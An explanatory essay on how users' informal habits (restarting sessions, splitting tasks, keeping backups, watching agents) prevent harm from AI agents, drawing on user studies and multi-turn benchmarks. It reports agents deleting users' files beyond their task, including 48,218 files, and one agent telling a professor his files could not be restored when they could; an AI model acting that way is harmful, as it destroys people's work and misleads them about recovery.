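# How experienced users' informal workarounds make AI agents safer, and what safety evaluations miss

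## What a user workaround is, and how it can protect people

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, as well as producing text. People who use agents a lot pick up informal ways of handling their faults, such as restarting an exchange that has gone wrong or keeping certain tasks away from the agent. These habits are workarounds because they get around a defect without fixing it. They can also prevent harm, but new users have had little chance to learn them.

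Suppose Ruth and Daniel, who work in the same accounts office, each ask the same agent to tidy the shared folder of supplier invoices. Each time, the agent sorts the files by month and starts deleting apparent duplicates, including several invoices that share a number but come from different suppliers. Ruth sees file names disappearing, stops the agent and restores the folder from yesterday's copy. She then tells the agent to sort by supplier and year, delete nothing, and list possible duplicates in a separate file. Daniel reads the agent's final message that the folder is tidy and turns to other work. The office learns that invoices are missing when a supplier asks about an unpaid bill.

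The agent made the same mistake both times, but only Daniel's request ended in harm. How much of the safety that people observe in AI agents comes from the agents, and how much from users like Ruth? Can we learn anything about Daniel's risk from a safety test in which someone like Ruth uses the agent?

Ruth and Daniel are invented, but similar cases have happened. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update page numbers in old lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. A Polish account of the case, PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026), reproduces the message Baude found after lunch, which stated that the files could not be restored. Baude recovered them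 through Dropbox, a file storage service, where a user who believed the message might never have looked.

### Agents, sessions and context

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. Agents act through software called tools. In the invoice case, the environment is the shared folder, and the agent's tools can list, move and delete files. An agent's error may already have changed the folder by the time anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's error is only text on a screen until somebody acts on it. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues give corrupted files and overwritten family photos as examples of the damage an agent that runs code can do.

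A prompt is the text that a user gives the agent. The model inside the agent reads the prompt as part of its context, which means everything it reads before its next reply: the developer's standing instructions, the earlier messages, the results that the tools have returned and the model's own earlier replies. A session is one continuous exchange, in which earlier messages stay in the model's input until the user starts a new one. (The boundary is not always clean. Some products condense a long session into a summary, and some carry notes from one session to the next.)

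This arrangement is why restarting is an option. If the agent wrote early on that invoices with matching numbers are duplicates, that sentence is still in the context when Ruth objects, and both can affect what the agent does next. A new session removes the sentence but doesn't bring back the deleted invoices, so Ruth also restores the folder.

Bansal and colleagues also list sensitivity to prompt and context, and randomness in the output, among the traits that make these models hard to explain to users. The agent might have handled the same request correctly at another time. One good result is therefore weak evidence that a wording works, or that the person who wrote it is skilled.

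### Workarounds, tacit knowledge and folk rules

Research on workarounds predates AI agents and comes mostly from studies of office and hospital software. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) defines a workaround as a goal-driven change to an existing way of working that lets people overcome, bypass or reduce an obstacle to their goals. This definition is deliberately broad and includes workarounds that solve the problem outright. The earlier definitions Alter collects are often narrower. IBM's, from 2006, describes an action that alleviates a computing problem "but which does not solve the problem". The narrow sense is more useful for AI agents because it makes clear that the defect remains. Ruth's restart changes nothing in the model, so Daniel can meet the same fault tomorrow.

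Alter's preconditions for a workaround include the ability to imagine it and carry it out, which new users lack. Daniel may have the same buttons as Ruth, but he does not know that there is anything to use them for. Alter also excludes changes caused by inattention or accident. A person who closes the program every evening, and so happens to start each day with a clean session, gets some of the benefit of restarting without having a workaround. If the product starts reopening old sessions by default, that person will lose the benefit without knowing what changed.

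A workaround can fit the definition and still be unsafe. In one of Alter's examples, from a study of nursing homes, the ordering software had a safeguard that blocked excessive doses of medication. Staff bypassed it by entering several doses of the same drug until they reached the full amount, instead of discussing the dose with the pharmacist or physician. Users of AI agents can also bypass safeguards, by approving every permission request unread or by rewording a request that the agent had good reason to decline. A user who rewords a request may not always know whether they are getting past a fault or a protection.

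Much of what Ruth does rests on tacit knowledge, a concept the philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and developed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He summarised it as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow. With AI agents, it is useful to extend the term to any know-how that a person applies but has not written down, whether or not they could. Ruth could easily write "keep a copy of the folder" in a manual, but she would find it harder to explain what made her look up when the sorting turned into deleting, and perhaps a manual could not convey that alertness.

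Users also pass on folk rules by word of mouth. These are informal rules about how to handle a model, and they are seldom tested. The idea derives from research on folk theories, the everyday explanations that people build for software whose workings they cannot see. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people perceive manipulative behaviour in language models, found that participants' explanations diverged. They speculated about the technical design and also attributed intentions and social motives to the model. A folk rule is the practical side of such a theory, and it can work even if the theory is wrong. For example, someone may restart long sessions in the mistaken belief that the agent gets tired, and the restart may still help because it clears the context. But the same belief could lead them to give the agent a rest and then carry on in the same session, which leaves the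 context unchanged.

### Safety layers, and why some go uncounted

The psychologist James Reason supplied the standard picture of how faults become accidents. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short paper for doctors, describes hazardous systems as having many defensive layers. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns; some are people, such as surgeons, pilots and control room operators; and some are procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, which Reason compares to the holes in slices of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no harm, but an accident can happen when holes in many layers briefly line up and let a hazard through.

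In the accounts office, the layers might include a confirmation box before any deletion, an office rule about copying folders before large changes, the storage system's own backups, and the user. These layers are less separate than they look, because the same person clicks the confirmation box, follows or forgets the copying rule, and decides whether to check the backups. An inattentive user can therefore weaken several of them at once.

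Reason also distinguishes active failures, the unsafe acts people commit on the spot, from latent conditions, the weaknesses left in a system by designers' and managers' earlier decisions. A model's tendency to treat matching invoice numbers as duplicates resembles a latent condition because it exists before anyone makes a request, and the developer could in principle find and remove it before it does damage. Reason lists inexperience and time pressure among the local conditions that designers' and managers' decisions produce. On this view, Daniel's inexperience partly results from how his office introduced the agent, and blaming him would leave the next new user at the same risk.

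It is debatable whether an ordinary user counts as a safety layer. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 quality and safety professionals who claimed to know Reason's model well, and only 14 said that a slice could represent a health care professional. Perneger had first marked that answer as wrong, but other experts advised him to reclassify it as ambiguous because a professional could be a barrier if their role was primarily to prevent errors or harm. Ruth fails that test, because her job is to pay suppliers. But Reason's own examples include surgeons, whose main job is to operate. It makes more sense to define a safety layer by its function, as anything that stands between a fault and the harm it could cause. By that definition, Ruth is a layer whenever she is watching. Restoring a copy softens the consequences of an agent's error, and only 14 of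 the 85 respondents recognised procedures of that kind as a layer, though they were volunteers, so the exact shares in the survey mean little.

A layer is unacknowledged when nobody lists it, measures it or checks that it is still there. The office backup is an acknowledged layer because the IT department lists it, tests it from time to time and gets an alert when it fails. Nobody lists or tests Ruth's habit of watching the file names, so if she goes on leave, or stops watching after a month of clean runs, the office loses a layer and nobody is alerted.

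Reason explains this neglect by describing reliability as "a dynamic non-event", a phrase he takes from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. People keep a system safe through timely adjustments, which attract little notice because the result is that nothing happens. Research on office work describes a similar neglect. According to *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, organisations rarely acknowledge their employees' workarounds. Even specialists in human reliability have tended to treat people only as a source of error. *Integrating Human Barriers in Human Reliability Analysis*, which deals with the energy sector, criticises traditional methods of estimating the likelihood of operator error because they usually neglect the operator's active part in preventing errors.

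### Avoid, notice, repair

A user can prevent harm by avoiding tasks or wording that tend to fail, by noticing failures, and by repairing them. This division is fairly close to Reason's, which splits error management into limiting dangerous errors and containing the damage from those that still occur. Reason also observes that organisations with unusually good safety records train their staff to recognise errors and recover from them.

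Avoiding happens before the agent starts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who knows an agent's strengths and weaknesses and delegates reading and summarising reports, but not the data analysis. Noticing can happen while the agent works or after it has finished. Bansal and colleagues stress the value of correcting misunderstandings before the agent takes an irrevocable action, so it is more useful to notice a problem early. Repair covers stopping the agent, undoing what it did and getting the task done some other way.

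Avoiding, noticing and repairing faults together determine how often harm follows. Let *f* be the share of a user's tasks on which the agent commits a harmful fault, *n* the share of those faults that the user notices in time, and *r* the share of noticed faults that the user repairs. The share of tasks that lead to harm is then *f* × (1 − *n* × *r*). Avoiding faults lowers *f*. As an invented example, suppose Ruth's choice of tasks and wording keeps *f* at 1%, and she notices 80% of faults and repairs 90% of those. Harm follows on about 3 of her tasks in a thousand. Daniel, with *f* at 2%, *n* at 30% and *r* at 50%, suffers harm on 17 in a thousand. Perfect backups would raise his *r* to 100%, but he would still suffer harm on 14 in a thousand because he cannot repair faults he has not noticed.

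The product's design determines how much the user can intervene at each point. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A collaborator who sees the agent repeating a search endlessly or inventing references can take over the work. A consultant may only be able to pause the agent or send it messages.

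In a case from September 2026, protection failed at all three points. InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) reports that a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. In the eleventh, a test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the working files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 files it should have left alone. This took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The developer's careful instruction had not prevented the fault, and there was almost no time to notice it. Recovery was harder too, because the agent had also deleted the history that Git, a program that records versions of files, could have used to restore them. Baude, by contrast, could recover his files through Dropbox. The account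 of the Claude Code case rests on the developer's own post on the forum Reddit, which has since disappeared.

Many Reddit users blamed the developer for neglecting basic good practice. Reason calls this the person approach and objects that it isolates the mistake from the system that made it easy.

### Tenure, AI fluency and domain expertise

Calling Ruth "experienced" doesn't specify what she has experience with. In 1993 the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen distinguished users by their knowledge of the subject, their experience with computers and their experience with the particular application. A similar division is needed for users of AI agents.

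Tenure is the time since a user signed up for a product. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) classes users as high-tenure if they signed up for Claude at least six months before the company collected its data. Tenure is easy to measure, but it isn't a direct measure of practice, since someone who opened an account a year ago and rarely used it would qualify. Anthropic reports that high-tenure users have developed "habits and strategies" and are more likely to get successful responses. The habits are a plausible inference from the higher success rate, but part of that difference could also arise because people who get poor results stop using Claude.

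AI fluency is skill at working with AI, which researchers have to infer from what people do. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) tracks 11 observable behaviours, and its first results come from 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai. Such an index can record that a user questioned an answer or refined a request, but not that they opened the folder to check or restored a copy, because those acts leave no trace in the conversation. The first results also link fluency to refinement over longer conversations. A user who abandons a bad session early and starts again produces two short conversations, and might look less fluent than someone who kept arguing for twenty messages.

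Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject. A bookkeeper who knows that two suppliers can use the same invoice number can spot the agent's mistake without knowing anything about language models. That knowledge does not help with recovering the files. Baude directs an institute for constitutional law, but his legal expertise had no bearing on whether Dropbox still held his notes. Because a person can have one of these kinds of experience and lack another, calling someone a "novice" means little without specifying which kind they lack.

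Studies usually measure one kind of experience, and readers then cite them as evidence about another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* concludes from the association between tenure and success in Anthropic's data that getting good results is a skill that improves with practice. That may well be true, but the data record days since sign-up rather than practice, and Claude itself judged whether each conversation reached its goal. Claude could count a conversation as a success even if an invoice was deleted and nobody mentioned it there.

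## What experienced users do and how they learn it

Ruth watched the agent work, stopped it, restored a copy and gave it a narrower instruction. Real users report the same habits and several others, though most of the evidence comes from software developers. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers working with agents and surveyed another 99. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 and analysed 102 Reddit threads. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who had used agents for a median of 12 months.

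Huang et al. and Park et al. selected participants mainly for domain expertise, in this case years of work in software. Developers also have better tools for undoing mistakes than most office workers do, so people in other jobs may have fewer of these habits.

### Avoiding faults

Users keep some tasks away from agents entirely. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, eight developers called agents unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work, and nobody called them suitable for it. One developer doesn't give agents critical components that have to be fast or secure. But people usually keep a task for convenience rather than because it is dangerous. When Wu and colleagues asked people why they worked without an agent, 59% answered that doing the task themselves was faster or easier, and 38% that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself. These users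 may be avoiding harm only as a by-product of saving time. If agents become quicker to direct, users may hand over the same tasks without asking whether the agents have become safer.

When users do hand over a task, some begin with a fully specified instruction, a single message that contains everything needed to do the task. One developer told Park and colleagues about writing down the situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for. Another, on Reddit, described a "change contract" that lists the files the agent may alter, the behaviour it should produce and what it must not touch.

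This is probably a minority habit. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 programming sessions in which developers rarely specified tasks at the start and refined their requests as they went. In ordinary chat, people may be growing less explicit. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found a shift of 14.9 percentage points away from spelling out the requested action. They suggest that users have come to expect the system to infer the action, and this expectation is riskier with an agent.

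Splitting a task limits how far the agent can go wrong before someone checks its work. Huang and colleagues observed one developer who wrote out three steps for a new feature and told the agent to do only the first. Two others had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using the agent in Cursor, a programming editor, to work on 33 open issues (unresolved bug reports and feature requests). Developers who divided the issue into subtasks resolved 83% of their issues, while those who gave the agent the whole issue in one prompt resolved 38%. The issues came from open-source projects that the developers had worked on before. Most of the developers were new to agents, and only three had used Cursor.

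That gap is large, but the sample is small and the developers chose their own approach. Those who split their issues also read the existing code more often, so their better results may partly reflect a better grasp of the problem. Splitting also took more work, averaging 11 prompts per issue compared with 7 without it.

An instruction to leave files alone may not be enough, as the Claude Code case showed. Some users therefore limit what the agent can do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% restricted the agent's access and 63% required an approval or a warning before risky actions. Huang and colleagues saw two developers use this kind of control by refusing extra software packages their agents tried to install.

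### Noticing faults

Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 57% watch the agent's output and intervene when they need to. They mostly intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned intervening because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. That could mean such commands are rare, or that users often miss them.

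Developers also watch their agents only intermittently. Park and colleagues added a separate stage called "Wait" to their account of how developers supervise agents, because participants distinguished it from monitoring. One participant watches YouTube while waiting. Another reads the agent's messages for a while, does something else, and stops the run if something looks badly wrong on returning.

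Permission requests are meant to involve the user at important moments, but users often approve them with little scrutiny. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among those who read the agent's code carefully. Respondents who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can be reasonable, so the 64% figure doesn't measure mistakes. But users who turn on approvals may get much less protection than the setting implies.

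Only 12% of the same respondents relied on another AI tool to review code. On Reddit, Park and colleagues found a developer who has Claude write a plan and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, criticise it. The two exchange comments until they agree, which is useful as long as they don't both make the same mistake.

### Repairing faults

The quickest way to correct an agent is to stop the run. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, developers stopped the agent early after 11% of their prompts. They stopped it more often when it took more than three actions (39%) than when it took three or fewer (9%). One developer saw that the agent was going wrong but let it finish because they feared that stopping it would break something. Another lost the test log they were reading when the agent ran new tests that nobody had requested. Someone new to agents may therefore notice a problem but not know whether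 it is safe to intervene.

Backups make intervening less frightening. Several developers told Huang and colleagues that they use version control programs such as Git to return to a working state. Cursor has a similar feature that resets the conversation and the code to an earlier point. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated it to every participant before the session, but participants used it on only 15% of the issues. The demonstration was evidently not enough to make using it a habit. Participants usually asked the agent to correct its own work instead. One participant thought this was often a mistake and recommended going back to an earlier point or explaining the task in more detail.

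Starting a new session is better established. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% said they often restart sessions that have become too long or confused. A restart also discards useful context, so users can ask the agent for a summary and carry it into the new session. Three of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed kept local files for a similar purpose. But experienced developers disagree about when to restart. In the same study, 29 survey respondents kept long chats to retain context, while others preferred short ones. The two groups may be working around different faults, since a long session can preserve both the requirements and the agent's earlier mistakes.

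*Should I Give Up Now?* (Tie, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed record of people trying to repair a model's errors. In the study, 21 students and five professional developers used ChatGPT to reproduce a web page, the students with GPT-4 in spring 2023 and the professionals with GPT-4o in May 2024. Participants had to put ChatGPT's code in place themselves, so the study concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. Many of the students had barely used a language model before, and nobody received training in prompting. The study therefore mostly shows people improvising repairs and is a useful contrast with the surveys of regular users.

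Tie and colleagues sorted the failures into nine types:

- incomplete answers, missing setup steps and outright errors
- overwhelming answers, overcomplicated answers and incorrect images
- answers that lacked context, answers that missed the point and answers that stayed the same after the user changed the prompt

They also identified twelve causes of failure. Five were attributed to the user, such as vague requests or skimming the reply, and seven to ChatGPT, such as losing track of the conversation or not showing where a change belonged. Many failures had causes on both sides. A vague request, for instance, does more damage when the model doesn't ask what the user meant. The researchers describe the division between user and ChatGPT causes as interpretive.

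Participants responded to failures in seven ways. The table also includes results from six more professionals, whom the researchers later observed using GPT-5.1.

| Response to a failed answer | People (of 26) | Cases, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Cases, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task into smaller parts | 19 | 32 | 12 |
| Reword the prompt without adding information | 14 | 25 | 9 |
| Test and correct the code by hand | 16 | 21 | 14 |
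| Point out the mistake to ChatGPT | 14 | 21 | 5 |
| Drop the request and move to another part of the task | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Add code or other details to the prompt | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Consult another source | 3 | 6 | 4 |

People in this study used splitting to fix faults, whereas the developers in *Sharp Tools* also used it from the start to avoid them. Novices may learn a habit by fixing faults and later use it to prevent them, although the study did not follow anyone long enough to show this.

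People can differ widely in how well they reword prompts. A professional said that if an answer had a problem, "you can just rephrase the prompt". A student who had run out of ideas said, "I don't know how else to prompt it", and gave up on ChatGPT. The researchers list who used each kind of strategy, and only one of the 26 participants is missing from every list, a student with a hardware background and the lowest self-rating in all three web languages involved. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that users have to be able to imagine a workaround before they can try it.

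Knowing when to stop repairing is also a skill. One professional found a useful tutorial online after four failed attempts, while a student had ten failures, blamed themselves and did not look elsewhere. At some point, 17 of the 26 participants wanted to give up on ChatGPT. The odds of wanting to give up were about 11 times as high when answers were unhelpful, but Tie and colleagues asked about this only once, after the session, so they could not link the wish to a particular answer. One professional already refused to use ChatGPT at work on any part of a project that had to function.

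### How common such behaviour is

Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, published in February 2026, is based on what users do in conversations with Claude rather than what they report in surveys. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier exchanges to refine the work. Users in these conversations showed an average of 2.67 other fluent behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest, and were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. But the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, which excludes people who took the first answer and left, so the 85.7% doesn't measure how often people accept a first answer.

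Users told Claude how they wanted it to work with them in only 30% of conversations. When a conversation produced a document, code or a similar product, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Anthropic suggests that a polished result may look as if it needs no checking, or that users may have tested it elsewhere, for example by running the code. Which explanation is right matters for agents because their work often consists of finished files.

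Anthropic's framework also contains 13 behaviours that the index omits because they happen outside the conversation. Anthropic calls them arguably some of the most consequential. The index covers one week in January 2026 and does not separate new users from experienced ones, so it gives a baseline for the behaviours it measures but does not show that people acquire them through practice.

### How users learn from trial, friends and forums

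Before ChatGPT existed, users of voice assistants formed simple ideas of how the devices worked, and these ideas did not develop over time, according to earlier research reviewed in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026). One likely reason is that a spoken interface cannot easily show users what they could ask for next. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) also reports that users of smart speakers struggled to discover what the devices could do.

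Habits from that period can persist even when they don't suit a newer system. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, found that participants with a lot of experience of virtual assistants kept addressing the chatbot as a system that takes commands, while frequent ChatGPT users adapted their prompts more flexibly.

Research on folk theories of algorithms helps to explain why users keep rewording prompts even when the fault lies elsewhere. These theories influence whom people hold responsible, which according to *The Siren Song of LLMs* may be the model, its designers or themselves. Seymour and colleagues saw a lot of self-blame among 20 students trying Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser for the first time. When it failed to find what they wanted, participants often thought a more specific or otherwise better prompt would have worked,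 a belief that gives users a reason to keep rewording.

The same students had already used other chatbots or voice assistants, and almost all had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies contradicted each other. Some tried to be as descriptive as possible, and others tried to be direct and concise. They had learned mainly by trial and error, with some help from friends and social media, and one had repeatedly searched online for ready-made prompts. Nobody mentioned guidance from the products' makers.

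It is hard to learn by trial and error when the same request can succeed one day and fail the next. Many of these students also believed that repeating a question later would bring the same answer, as long as Copilot's sources had not changed. Someone who believes this would see little point in retrying and would infer too much from a single success. People with more software experience still rely on guesswork. A developer in the study by Huang and colleagues also described prompting as "trial and error", and 13 of the survey respondents kept mixing strategies.

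Forums let users share what they have learned on a much larger scale. Park and colleagues analysed 102 Reddit threads containing 12,912 comments. In a random sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervising agents. Of these, 366 were about reviewing finished work, 230 about updating instructions and other material for later use, and only 73 about monitoring an agent as it ran. The researchers had picked threads rich in such passages, so the counts don't represent Reddit as a whole. Still, they are consistent with the suspicion that habits people can easily describe spread more readily than the alertness that made Ruth look up.

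Vendors also offer tips. Anthropic, drawing on its index, advises users to stay in the conversation, question polished results and tell Claude how they want it to work with them. The first tip is based on a correlation, and Anthropic acknowledges it does not know whether one behaviour causes another. A novice could also read "stay in the conversation" as advice against starting a new session, even though many regular agent users often start one. The tip makes sense for improving a decent first answer, but less so for a session that has already gone wrong.

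### Instruction files, and rules without reasons

Users can also write down what they have learned in an instruction file, a text file, often with a name such as AGENT.md, that the agent reads at the start of a session. Park and colleagues found that developers used these files to record preferences, constraints and lessons from earlier work. One participant's company accumulates shared material of this kind and uses it in later plans, so colleagues can benefit from each other's corrections. Huang and colleagues found that 18 of 99 survey respondents used standing rules for their agents. Some rules described the project and others gave general guidance. Two of the developers the researchers observed used rules to correct the agent's behaviour.

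An instruction file can thus give a novice part of an expert's protection without the novice knowing it is there. But the file contains only what the expert managed to write down, and the agent may not follow it. When Tie and colleagues repeated their study with GPT-5.1, they attributed 12 cases to the model ignoring explicit instructions in the prompt.

People often write down a rule without the reason for it. Suppose Ruth adds the line "never delete duplicate invoices; list them in a separate file" because she knows that the agent confuses invoices from different suppliers. A colleague who has only the rule may let the agent merge two suppliers' records, because merging isn't deleting. The agent also has only the rule to go on.

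If the reason for a rule is written down, people can also tell when the rule has expired. One respondent told Huang and colleagues that a few months earlier developers had to break tasks into small pieces to get good results, but that newer models handled larger tasks surprisingly well. If a file contains only "work in small steps", nobody can tell whether the instruction still prevents errors or merely slows the work. Someone may then delete it to save time, even if it was also meant to let a person check each step. Ruth could avoid much of this by adding half a sentence on why the rule exists, with the date and the model that made the mistake. Her colleagues could then test whether the mistake still occurs before they drop the rule.

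## Why new sessions, rewording and retries help, and when they do not

Many users restart sessions, reword requests and retry without knowing why these habits work. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with simulated users and models that produce text or code, rather than with agents working on users' real files.

### How a session goes wrong

A session often goes wrong because the user's first message leaves something out and the model guesses instead of asking. That guess then becomes part of the input for every later reply, alongside the user's messages. When the user supplies the missing detail, the model may patch the old answer instead of working out a new one.

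A school maths problem used in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these steps. Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours", which would be right if nothing melted. It could then patch this answer by adding the 72 minutes Jay needs to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in three hours. The new answer, 4 hours and 12 minutes, is still wrong because snowballs keep melting while he makes the replacements.

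Laban and colleagues identify four model behaviors that contribute to such failures. Models propose complete answers too early. They rely on their earlier wrong attempts, which makes their answers longer. They give too much weight to the first and last messages and neglect those in between. They also write long replies, which tend to contain more assumptions. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others, and their replies were 33% longer on average.

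### The same request, whole and in pieces

To measure the damage, Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces that together held the same information. The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message to each of 15 models. The researchers also gave each model the original instructions, each in a single message. They ran every combination ten times and simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

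Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces, and every model did worse on every task. The researchers then measured aptitude and unreliability separately, which an average combines. Aptitude is how well a model does in a good run, defined as the 90th percentile of its scores on an instruction. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that scores 90 in good runs and 80 in bad ones has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 10. If its bad runs fall to 30, its aptitude stays at 90 but its unreliability rises to 60.

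Aptitude fell by 16% (15% in the paper's 2026 conference version) and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart. The models could usually still do the task, but not reliably, so a second attempt has a good chance of going better.

To check whether rewriting the instructions had caused the loss, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces as a list in one message. The models kept 95.1% of their original score, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several messages. In a smaller test with 31 instructions and two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

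Laban and colleagues also tried restating the request without leaving the conversation. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the user gave the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a final message restating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
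| Each message repeats all the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful for deciding whether to restart. In both, the model gets every piece in a single message before its last answer, but in the fourth row that message comes after the old conversation. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the old conversation than without it. This is good evidence for starting again and saying everything at once, although it comes from two models that are now old.

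The researchers likewise advise users whose conversation is going badly to collect all the requirements into a single instruction and start a new conversation with it. They add that, anecdotally, early users of these products "are aware that LLMs get lost in conversation", citing a Reddit thread in which Cursor users recommended starting new conversations "whenever they can".

This study used a simulated user, so it did not observe real people restarting conversations. The simulated user was unusually cooperative, always supplying every detail in the end and never giving up. The scoring was also generous, because a conversation counted as a success if any answer along the way was correct. Laban and colleagues therefore expect real conversations to go worse.

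Splitting a task can still work well if each part makes sense by itself. Among the developers in *Sharp Tools*, splitting tasks went with much better results. When Laban and colleagues had models translate a document a few sentences at a time, scores did not fall, because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer. A user can safely hand over step one of a plan and check it before moving on, as long as the message contains everything that step needs.

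### What has changed with newer models

Laban's scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. He later tested models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same six tasks on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between scores on whole and split instructions was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on whole instructions but not the smallest gap, so a model's score on complete requests is a poor guide to how well it handles incomplete ones. These gaps are in points, not percentages, and count only the final answer, so they can't be compared directly with Laban's 39%.

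The remaining losses depend heavily on the task. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks adapted from Laban's. The models averaged 91.7% when a task came in one message and 55.4% when it was split across several. In programming, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 97% to 88%. On database queries, both fell from 94% to 42–43%. Seven of the eight models, including some small ones, scored between 36% and 43% on split database tasks. Such similar results from such different models suggest that something in the test itself also lowers the scores.

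Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user propose a change and then reject it. Accuracy fell by another 8 points, although a rejected change should make no difference. In about 60% of the new errors, the final answer contained the rejected idea. Accuracy also dropped by 7.5 points when a single complete message contained both the proposal and its rejection. If Ruth collects her requirements for a new session, she should therefore leave out the options she decided against.

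Users also change what they are asking for, and this may now matter more than leaving out details. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested GPT 5.5 on school maths problems. It got 99% right when the problem came in one message, 96% when the user revealed two of the details later, and 87.5% when the user moved to a related task twice. With two late details, two revisions and two changes of task, accuracy fell to 80.5%. Late details mattered more in a search test, where they alone lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 46%. Still, the maths results support starting a new session for a new task, as many users already do.

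Requests can also grow until they no longer make sense. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated beginner who asks for help with an inventory spreadsheet, then adds barcode scanning, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting, and finally asks for a timeline of a couple of months. The model identified the project as very complex but still supplied a plan. Nine models passed 25% of such scenarios on average, although they passed at least 87% of those that mainly required keeping track of details. When the researchers merged each failed conversation into one message, the models passed many of them. Summaries and self-correction within the same conversation raised the overall pass rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

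However, staying in a session can work well. *UserSWE* (2026) tests programming agents with a simulated user who keeps responding to their work. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in its first turn, but GPT-6-Astra had solved the most by the eighth, when the four leading agents had solved between 76% and 82%. Someone who restarted after every imperfect first answer would miss some of those later successes. A habit learned on one agent also may not suit another.

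### What a new session throws away

A restart removes the model's useful replies along with its mistakes. Li and colleagues measured both effects. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. On the four tasks with clear right and wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

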